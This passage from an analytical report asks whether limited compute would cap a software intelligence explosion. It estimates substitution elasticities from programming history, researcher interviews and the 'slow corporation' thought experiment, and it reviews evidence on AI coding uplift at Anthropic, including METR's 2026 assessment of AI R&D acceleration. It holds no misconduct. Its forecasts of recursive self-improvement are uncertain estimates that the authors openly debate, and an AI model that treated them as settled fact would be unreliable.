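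One missing input is the software that programmers already have. Vienneau suggests a model in which labour, hardware and existing software produce new hardware and new software. In such a model, a programmer who can reuse a text-sorting library is more productive even on an old computer. A function with only two inputs attributes that gain to whichever input was growing, which for an individual programmer was compute.

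Hardware deserves some of the credit too, because many tools needed powerful machines. For example, a programmer with a computer ten times as fast could use one of the slow automatic programming systems of the early 1950s and still get results as quickly as before. Looking back on Fortran, Backus thought far more powerful languages would already be in use if anyone had found a way to run them efficiently.

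Faster hardware could also make a tool harder to build. Early computers did floating-point arithmetic with subroutines so slow that they masked the other inefficiencies of automatic programming. The IBM 704 did this arithmetic in hardware, ten times faster. Backus recalls that this left inefficiencies "nowhere to hide", so the Fortran team had to write a much better compiler.

When a tool succeeds because computing is cheap, some of the gain is a return to compute. But such a tool saves labour by using more compute. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would need methods that save compute by using more labour, and the gains from labour-saving tools are no evidence that researchers would find such methods.

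Programmers also had 50 years to adapt. They could wait for better languages, train a new generation and redesign the way they worked, so an elasticity estimated over those 50 years is probably too high for the first months of a software intelligence explosion.

Smaragdakis's choice of task adds to the upward bias, because it leaves out the work that faster machines help with least.

### Reasons they may be too low

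The project databases have the opposite fault. If programmers used their gains mainly to improve software quality, a fit to function points would make it look as if compute had not helped them.

*Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* compares this with research on two-career families in Silicon Valley, where technology had let people take on more responsibilities instead of making their lives easier. On this view, people complain about slow software development because their expectations have risen. Programmers' jobs also grew, which lowers measured output per hour. DeLong contrasts earlier programmers, whose advantage was keeping a complex program in mind and knowing the compiler's quirks, with present-day developers, whose skills spread over many kinds of work.

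Software also came to need more computation, so programmers' usable compute grew less than raw hardware power did. If an ordinary build or test now takes 1,000 times as much computation as its equivalent did 50 years ago, usable compute per programmer grew 34,000-fold, not 34-million-fold. With equal weights, the 320-fold gain would then imply a σ of 1.04 and no ceiling. The tenfold gain would imply a σ of 0.78 instead of 0.77.

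The same adjustment lowers the estimates from spending. If each build needs 1,000 times as much computation, the price of a build has fallen by a factor 1,000 times smaller than the price of computing has. In the 1-cent case with Nordhaus's prices, σ drops from 0.83 to 0.74. So heavier software is not a general argument for a high σ, because it moves the two methods' estimates in opposite directions.

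The record also understates what better researchers, rather than more researchers, could achieve. Tadepalli points out that standard models of research add all researchers into one total. Such models implausibly imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A laboratory probably cannot match one excellent researcher by hiring many poor ones, and by the same reasoning an AI system better than any human researcher might achieve things that no number of people could.

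Programming history provides almost no evidence about workers whose ability falls outside the human range. In Boehm's cost model, programmers' ability affects cost far more than quick access to the machine does, but the model covers only differences among human programmers.

Speed and judgement would also affect a compute shortage differently. Researchers who think faster still have to wait for the same experiments, while those with better judgement can reduce the shortage directly by choosing experiments that teach them more. An estimate of σ from programming captures neither effect, and it is a particularly poor guide if AI systems improve mostly in judgement.

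### Scarcity in the opposite direction

Compute became abundant in programming but would be scarce in a software intelligence explosion. These estimates therefore carry over only if the symmetry of the CES function holds, and that symmetry could fail in either direction.

Greenblatt, in his exchange with Davidson, described one way the inference from programming history could fail. More compute might always speed up progress, while extra labour could speed it up only to some multiple that hardly depends on the amount of compute. Programmers could then have gained steadily from better machines even if this limit were low for AI research. Greenblatt thought it strange that extra labour would then eventually become worthless if compute and labour grew together. Davidson found that less strange, because at some point researchers might be unable to design better experiments or learn anything from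 smaller ones.

Symmetry could also fail in the direction that favours an explosion, if researchers have better ways around a shortage of compute than programmers had around a shortage of labour. Chan and colleagues mention one such way, finding improvements to algorithms without running experiments.

Early programmers did substitute some labour for compute. In 1954 the Fortran team wrote that existing systems offered a choice between "easy coding and slow execution or laborious coding and fast execution". The easy systems ran five to ten times slower, so writing machine instructions by hand saved 80–90% of the computer's time. Sackman and colleagues found a saving of only 28% when they made programmers wait for the computer.

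The evidence from programming gives some support to the idea that abundant researchers could find ways to use less compute, but it concerns finished programs. AI researchers can similarly rewrite training code to use fewer operations. These reductions will run out as the code approaches the limits of the hardware, and researchers will still need to run the experiment.

Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level code that performs a model's arithmetic already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double the speed. They expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the research process until another part limits progress. Elasticities would change during a spurt, so the σ that best fits its start could be much too high for its end.

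The 34-million-fold rise in compute per programmer does not remove this problem. The rise is far larger than the twofold variation behind many economic estimates, but the fits use only the start and end of the period. If programmers had a σ near 1 for 30 years and a much lower one afterwards, the calculation would return a single value in between. Forethought adds that economists use the CES form mainly for its convenient theoretical properties, with little evidence that it is the right one. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that models of research may fail for extremely large amounts of labour. For AI research, the ratio of compute to labour would also move away from the range that programmers experienced.

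### Values the record can rule out

Despite these problems, the changes in programming were large enough to rule out some values of σ for compute and programmers' labour, most clearly those that imply strong substitution. If σ had been 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's main estimate for AI laboratories, compute spending would have risen from 33 cents to almost $900 million per dollar of pay, even with the slower fall in prices. Output per programmer would have grown about 3.5-million-fold. No plausible error in measuring output or prices could reconcile these figures with what happened.

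Even a σ of 1.2 would have raised compute spending to between $5 and $19 per dollar of pay, and ordinary software companies spend far less than that on development machines. Strong substitution over one decade would therefore be a poor basis for forecasting what happens when the ratio of inputs changes by many orders of magnitude. The laboratory estimate could still be right, because a researcher can use extra compute to train more models, while a programmer soon has no more tests to run.

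Very low values of σ are also hard to reconcile with what employers spend on computing. If σ were 0.5, an employer would now spend between $2 and $52 a year on computing for a developer who earns $150,000. The laptop alone costs about $1,000 a year, which suggests a σ of at least 0.7. This lower limit is less certain than the upper one, because new tools gave programmers new uses for computing and may have kept spending up even if σ was low.

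For programming, that leaves an elasticity of roughly 0.7 to 1.1. If the same range applied to AI research with equal weights, abundant labour could make progress at most five times as fast at an elasticity of 0.7, and there would be no limit at 1 or above.

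## Expert judgements about compute bottlenecks

The programming record leaves the answer very uncertain, so the expectations of people who run AI experiments are also relevant. When five of them imagined having 900 times as much research labour, they estimated speedups ranging from 1.5 to 20 times.

### Nine hundred times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each person at their company was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills that thought 30 times as fast. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had extra chips to run the copies. The interviewees then estimated how long a given number of years of ordinary progress would take.

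| Researcher | Ordinary progress and the time it would take | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2–2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3; 5–10 |

Most of the researchers thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said that experiments already had to queue for compute. They disagreed about how far labour could get around this constraint. Coding makes up most of the cost of a small experiment, so fast coders could run many more of them. But small experiments can give misleading results. One researcher pointed out that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Large experiments would gain less from better debugging, because laboratories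 usually find the bugs in smaller runs first.

The interviewers also asked about four savings separately: experiments without bugs, better designs, smaller experiments wherever possible, and better allocation of people and chips. Multiplying Researcher 5's answers gives a speedup of about 1.5, half that researcher's lowest overall estimate. Multiplying Researcher 3's gives at least 400, or 20 times that researcher's overall estimate. This method is crude, because some of the answers cover only the experimental part of a project. Still, mismatches this large suggest that the researchers gave their overall estimates from general impressions rather than by combining the separate savings.

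The answers, which have a geometric mean of about 5, can be converted into elasticities. If half of AI progress comes directly from growing compute, which extra researchers would not speed up, software progress would have to be nine times as fast to make total progress five times as fast. With equal weights and 900 times the labour, the CES function then gives a σ of about 0.81 and a speed ceiling of about 21. The lowest answer, 1.5, gives a σ of 0.5, and the highest, 20, gives about 1.05. The range of σ across these five people, who work in the same industry, is therefore about as wide as the range consistent with the programming record.

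Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The script may also have shaped the answers, because interviewees were asked what bottlenecks would remain and then whether abundant labour could get around each one. One interviewee was glad that others expected a compute bottleneck, because a software-only singularity "just sounds terrifying", so hope may have influenced the answers too.

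### Forecasts of automation

Epoch AI's interviews from the same year covered more people but asked a different question. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers and engineers what AI would automate in their own work over the next five years. Two expected agents that could write and run experiments from a plain-language description, which might automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected a modest effect, and one of them thought an assistant could raise productivity by 20–50% at most.

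Three participants mentioned compute as an obstacle, mainly because running the agents requires chips that a laboratory might prefer to use for experiments or larger models. That would limit the amount of AI labour it had, not how useful the labour was. Another participant doubted that automating the coding would help much, because a researcher who writes the code for a new experiment learns which decisions might later explain a strange result.

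Both sets of interviews predate today's coding agents. Toner and colleagues report that by July 2025 an employee of a frontier company had used AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than one person could have built alone. Owen's five-year forecasts are therefore out of date, but the judgements about compute are less dated, because an agent that writes an experiment's code does not reduce the computation the experiment needs.

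Answers in more recent surveys vary with who is asked and what they are told to assume. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records at general forecasting, whether AI progress from compute and algorithms combined would run at three times its recent pace for two years before 2029. The median probabilities were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When they were told to assume that AI had first outperformed people on month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The experts gave a tripling more than a 50% chance only on the assumption that a panel had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted it even then.

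Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier companies. Forethought's five interviewees all came from companies, so a broader sample would probably have given lower estimates.

### Better researchers and less compute

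The surveys in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, come closer to the question of fixed compute. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in the first version. The forecasters had guessed 4 before seeing the answers. When the comparison covered only skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, the median was 3.25.

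Researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments, and people who have worked with both excellent and average colleagues have some basis for judging how much this helps. But nobody has worked at a company where every researcher is as good as its best. The sample is also poor, because it consists of eight friends of two forecasters who expect rapid progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used informal polls to estimate how much faster thinking would speed up AI research. Someone who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought, so the polls asked researchers how much they would slow down with less compute. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier researchers, whose work needs more compute, and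 extrapolated to 22% with a thirtieth of the compute. Thinking 30 times as fast would then speed up progress about sevenfold (30 × 0.22).

This cleverly replaces an unimaginable situation with a familiar one, since most researchers have had to work with less compute than they wanted. But the sevenfold figure depends on the adjustment from 60% to 40%, for which the forecasters had no data. Extrapolating the original answer in a straight line on a logarithmic scale would have given about 14 instead of seven.

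The same six people thought ten times as much compute would make them only 1.18 times as fast. Their two answers together fit a σ of about 0.64, but with a weight on compute of only 0.12, so the ceiling is still about 40 times their current speed. The weight would be much higher for researchers who train large models, so their ceiling would be lower.

### The slow corporation

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, expands Greenblatt's thought experiment about a company with slow researchers into a comparison of three imaginary companies. Each company's working time represents how fast its staff think, and the number of chips varies so that all three have the same total compute.

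| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | No better than today's median | Similar to today's companies | World's best |
| Advanced AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar step in the same direction, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. His best guess is about twentyfold. A sceptic has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at exactly today's level.

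A low elasticity of substitution between compute and labour provides such an explanation. Suppose the two have equal weights today, and only the staff's thinking speed changes, by a factor of 50. With a Cobb-Douglas function, slowing staff down makes progress 7 times slower, and speeding them up makes it 7 times faster. With a lower elasticity (ρ = −0.4), progress is 14 times slower in the first case but only 3.5 times faster in the second. A sceptic can therefore accept Greenblatt's guess about SlowCorp and still expect a small gain from automation.

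Greenblatt and Lifland consider a version of this objection: companies already balance their spending on staff and compute, so a big change in either direction leaves one input short. In reply, they repeat Greenblatt's point about the growth of compute since AlexNet and add that companies cannot buy much faster or much better researchers at any price, so present spending does not show what such researchers would be worth.

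They also adjust for other differences between the two steps. Large teams duplicate work, so SlowCorp loses only four-fifths of its staff while AutomatedCorp's staff grows 50-fold. A week is an awkwardly short time to start a project, so they suggest giving SlowCorp two. Staff quality is harder to balance, because SlowCorp loses its best researchers, who matter most, whereas AutomatedCorp mainly raises everyone else to their level.

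In their most interesting reply, they imagine aliens who have our computers but think 50 times more slowly than we do. The aliens could make the same argument about automation, and their AutomatedCorp would think about as fast as we do. If we cannot tell whether we are in the aliens' position, we should expect the two steps to have similar effects.

But the aliens might be able to tell. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights on Earth, compute would have a weight of only about 17% in their research, because they would have far more of it than they could use. They could discover this by giving some teams more chips and seeing little benefit. Experiments could therefore reveal our own position too. Without them, the argument shows that a sceptic needs a reason to think extra labour stops helping near today's level, but it doesn't rule out such a reason.

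In an online discussion, one reader objected that SlowCorp would fail at first mostly because it had not adapted its working methods, which were designed for a ratio very different from 625,000 chips per researcher. A company that had always had slow staff and abundant chips would have automated its searches and designed its training runs accordingly. It would do better than the SlowCorp that people imagine, but it is hard to say how much better. Slow adaptation could hold back AutomatedCorp too, though that company would have 50 years of working time to adapt.

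### From judgements to a range of 2 to 32

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) collects estimates of how much software progress would speed up in the interviewers' scenario of 30 copies at 30 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden use these estimates to set the starting speed in their model of the explosion.

| Method | Speedup in software progress |
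|---|---|
| Five interviewees, overall estimates | 10 |
| Same interviewees, separate savings multiplied together | 28 |
| Slowdown with less compute, from *Takeoff Forecast* | 21 |
| List of specific savings, from *Takeoff Forecast* | 5 for a superhuman coder; 417 for a superhuman researcher |
| Slow corporation | Large, but no figure |
| Cobb-Douglas function | 15 |

The first two figures are the interviewees' geometric means of 5 and 14, doubled on the assumption that software accounts for half of AI progress. The 21 appears to be the sevenfold gain from speed multiplied by the threefold gain that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed would come from having 30 times as many researchers. They thought their own figure of 417 was too high.

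For the last row, Davidson and Houlden give labour a weight of 0.5. Thinking 30 times as fast then speeds up progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by only 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8 times, because they duplicate work. Multiplied together, the two effects speed up progress 15 times.

They then choose a lower range to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements before full automation. Their range for the speedup runs from 2 to 32, with a 25% chance for each doubling: 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16, and 16 to 32. The median is 8.

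The choice matters because doubling the initial speed makes everything in their model happen twice as fast. With these and other assumptions, they estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten.

The methods that appear to agree in the table are not independent. The first two rows come from the same five people, and the next two from the same pair of forecasters. The calculation in the last row assumes a σ of 1, which is the point in dispute. With a ρ of −0.4 instead, the same inputs give a speedup of 4.3, well within the chosen range.

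The range therefore allows for a severe compute bottleneck at the start, but the model does not allow for one later because it keeps using a Cobb-Douglas function, in which adding labour can keep speeding up progress until software nears its physical limits. With a ρ of −0.4, by contrast, progress could never exceed about six times today's pace. A sceptic and an enthusiast who agree on an initial speedup of 4 could therefore still disagree completely about the following year.

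Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, also has a lower estimate for a related case in which compute keeps growing and no explosion occurs. In that case, software progress speeds up 3.3-fold and AI progress overall speeds up 2.1-fold. The two estimates can both be right, because this one is for the lasting growth rate and the other is for the jump when 900 times the labour first arrives.

### What researchers are in a position to know

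*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the December 2025 successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, puts full automation of coding three to five years later than before and attributes much of that change to smaller expected speedups from partial automation. Even people describing AI tools they already use may think about how much faster they work, and METR (2026) expects this to overstate how much more value they produce.

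Estimates for 900 times the labour are even harder, because researchers must extrapolate several orders of magnitude beyond their experience. To do so, they have to assume something about how labour and compute combine, so their estimates can't be evidence for that assumption. The guess that researchers would work at 40% of their speed with a tenth of the compute appears in *Takeoff Forecast* and also underlies Greenblatt's earlier weight for compute, so agreement between those forecasts adds little evidence.

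Researchers are better placed to judge how much of their present compute they waste. They know which runs failed because of a bug, which ones they should have stopped early, and which ones a smaller model could have replaced. If a third of a laboratory's experiment compute goes on such runs, eliminating them would allow 50% more useful experiments on the same chips. Laboratories could check researchers' estimates against their own records. The estimates would quantify one of the main savings that Davidson expects from abundant labour, although a laboratory can eliminate the same waste only once.

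## What AI coding tools have changed since 2025

In the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day as they had in 2024. That probably made its researchers two to three times as productive, and by October its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Fortran, too, sped up coding more than it sped up the whole job. But Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power over the same period, and nobody outside the company knows how much.

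### Trials of the tools

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025, when coding assistants were much weaker. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, and he attributes the slowdown partly to their inexperience with the tools. The result is out of date as a measure of how AI affects developers' speed, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

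METR started a larger trial in August 2025. The ten developers who returned took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out a slowdown. In February 2026 METR called the results an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI to help with. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it struggled to time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

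The missing tasks could hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take three hours, and AI makes five of them three times as fast but doesn't help with the others. Using AI would cut the total from 30 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial finds no benefit.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gets around this by giving everyone AI. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain.

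At Smaragdakis's rate of one doubling every six years, a 1.8-fold gain in productivity would take about five years. Both figures come from small, well-specified jobs, so the comparison is fairer than most. Still, speeding up a script is the kind of work AI does best, because a timer shows immediately whether a change helped. The 1.8 figure also covers only people's active hours and excludes any difference in how much computation the two models used.

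### Eight times as much code

Claude wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. Fortran spread about as quickly in the late 1950s.

Earlier tools hardly changed the number of lines each person wrote, so counting lines missed the improvement in productivity. With AI, according to Kwa, that number rose to 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Counting lines now probably exaggerates the gain, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true rise in productivity.

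The figure is also less exact than it looks, because Anthropic compares 2026 with 2021–25 in one place and with 2024 in another. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024 but rose during 2025, so the two baselines should give different figures. Anthropic refers to the typical engineer, while Kwa treats the figure as an average over everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months. A few people running many agents could raise the average without much change in the typical engineer's output.

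Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had not been willing to put an engineer on those errors for that long, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's usual work.

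### Kwa's formula for uplift

Kwa's calculation turns extra code into uplift, which here means the factor by which every researcher would have to speed up at everything to be as productive without AI. Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and g the factor by which AI raises the code they write per hour. If AI doesn't help with the rest of their work, uplift is

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

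In this formula, σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work, such as reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. It does not measure substitution between research labour and compute.

Anthropic reports the total amount of code, M, but not g. The two differ because researchers change how much time they spend coding. If they divide their time in the most productive way, then

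M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

When σ is 1, the formula for uplift simplifies to U = g^β. Researchers then divide their time as they did before, so all the extra code comes from writing faster and g equals M. If they produce eight times as much code and originally spent half their time coding, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Other values of σ give almost the same uplift, as Kwa's results for β = 0.5 show:

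| σ between coding and other research work | Gain in code per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is low, extra code is not worth much without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding and have many more hours for everything else. They could produce eight times as much code in that reduced time only if AI had made them extremely fast at coding. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

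This agreement is partly luck, because σ barely affects the result when M is close to 7.4. If code output rose 30-fold, uplift would be about 3.5 with a σ of 0.5 and 5.5 with a σ of 1. The method will therefore become less informative if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

The results depend far more on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa uses 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With eight times as much code, a share of 30% implies an uplift of only 1.9, while 70% implies 4.3. Published estimates of this share for software developers vary several-fold, so the choice of 50% deserves more attention than it gets.

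The eightfold figure does count against Amdahl's law's assumption that researchers always need code and other work in fixed proportions. If they did, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they wrote. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, since a lower value would mean that researchers now spend less than 17% of their time coding. Anthropic could check this by measuring how much time its staff spend coding.

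A 2.8-fold uplift would fit the history of programming tools well, since it is close to General Motors' overall saving with Fortran. But AI produced its gain within a year and a half, and the tools are still improving.

### Wordy code and low-value code

The uplift is lower if AI writes more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code changes were 1.2 to 2.6 times as long with it (95% interval). Kwa divides the eightfold rise by 1.83, the middle of that range, to get a 4.4-fold rise. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.1.

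Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code by late 2025, when output was 2.5 times its old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones in use then. The later rise from 2.5 to 8 times should therefore be mostly real. This argument is reasonable, but it weakens if researchers stop reading the code, because people who have to review a program have a reason to keep it short.

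AI also speeds up writing some kinds of code more than others. Kwa tries a version in which the speedup on important code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If low-stakes code used to take 90% of coding time, AI must have made it 9.4 times as fast to write and important code 2.1 times as fast, and uplift falls to 2.33. If low-stakes code used to take 30%, the speedups are 45 times and 3.6 times, and uplift is 2.66.

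Some new code is barely useful. For example, staff at METR have used AI to diagram how all of a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. The formula already assumes that extra code is worth less than the first lines a researcher would write. But it also assumes that people stop when their time would be better spent elsewhere, and they may keep going because directing AI agents is fun. Much of Anthropic's new code may also go into products that bring in revenue without advancing research.

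One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Together, these discounts would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code and an uplift of 1.6. But Kwa's calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, which seems reasonable, although 1.6 is hard to rule out.

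### What staff think

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without any AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

When Greenblatt discussed the claim for Redwood Research, he thought a fourfold uplift very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55. He pointed out that if the uplift were really fourfold, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings. People who say they produce four times as much may be thinking only of the tasks that AI does well.

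METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Developers in the 2025 trial got even the direction of the effect wrong, so the amount of merged code is probably a better guide than the poll.

### Work that compilers never did

Earlier tools left people to decide what to build. Anthropic has some evidence that AI is starting to help people decide what to research, though most of it comes from narrow tests.

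Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these numbers don't mean that the model has better judgement than researchers in general. The improvement over five months is more informative, provided that the judge doesn't favour newer versions of itself.

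Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and the scoring.

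The agents chose experiments, which compilers and other earlier tools did not do. However, their solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which is what sceptics who see large experiments as the bottleneck would predict.

AI can also reduce the need for compute. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. If Anthropic could even double the speed of its real training code, it could run twice as many experiments on the same chips. But its engineers have presumably optimised that code already, so it has much less room for improvement than the code in the test.

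There is also some support here for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to remain the bottleneck in deciding what to build and in vouching for the result. Anthropic says that people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, and that human review will slow the work down if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic has also started using Claude to review code. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chatbot website.

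### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI research needs compute as well as labour, so making researchers more productive speeds up progress by a smaller factor. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, Kwa's productivity uplift of 2.83 would make progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had sped up its progress by well short of a factor of two.

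Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's August risk report still put the effect below a doubling, but with less confidence than before, because the company's most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report was closer to a doubling, with a central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

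METR saw the private version during the closest outside look at an AI laboratory so far, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

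In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and describe what was removed, but it adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

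The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that an earlier estimate was lower because it left out the latest internal models.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
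|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, before adding the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of ordinary progress in one year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one method, and the choice of method matters more. At 1.1, the bottom of the range, progress would have barely sped up.

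The drop to 1.4 when METR includes other developers is also hard to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. AECI covers only well-specified tasks, and Narayanan expects AI research tools to be most useful for improving performance on such tasks, so progress on messier work could be slower.

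METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. The 80% figure is much weaker than the estimate of the pace itself. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had METR's reasons for the 80% figure removed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.

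Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. In its favour, METR had access that nobody else has had, and its staff had not expected to find much acceleration. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evidence deserves some weight because it changed the minds of people who expected otherwise, even though the rest of us can't see it.

Google DeepMind reports a similar effect but gives less evidence. On 29 November 2026 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major reason for the laboratory's recent progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. This definition is much weaker than Anthropic's, which requires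 full autonomy, and it would cover a good coding assistant. More frequent releases are also poor evidence of faster progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

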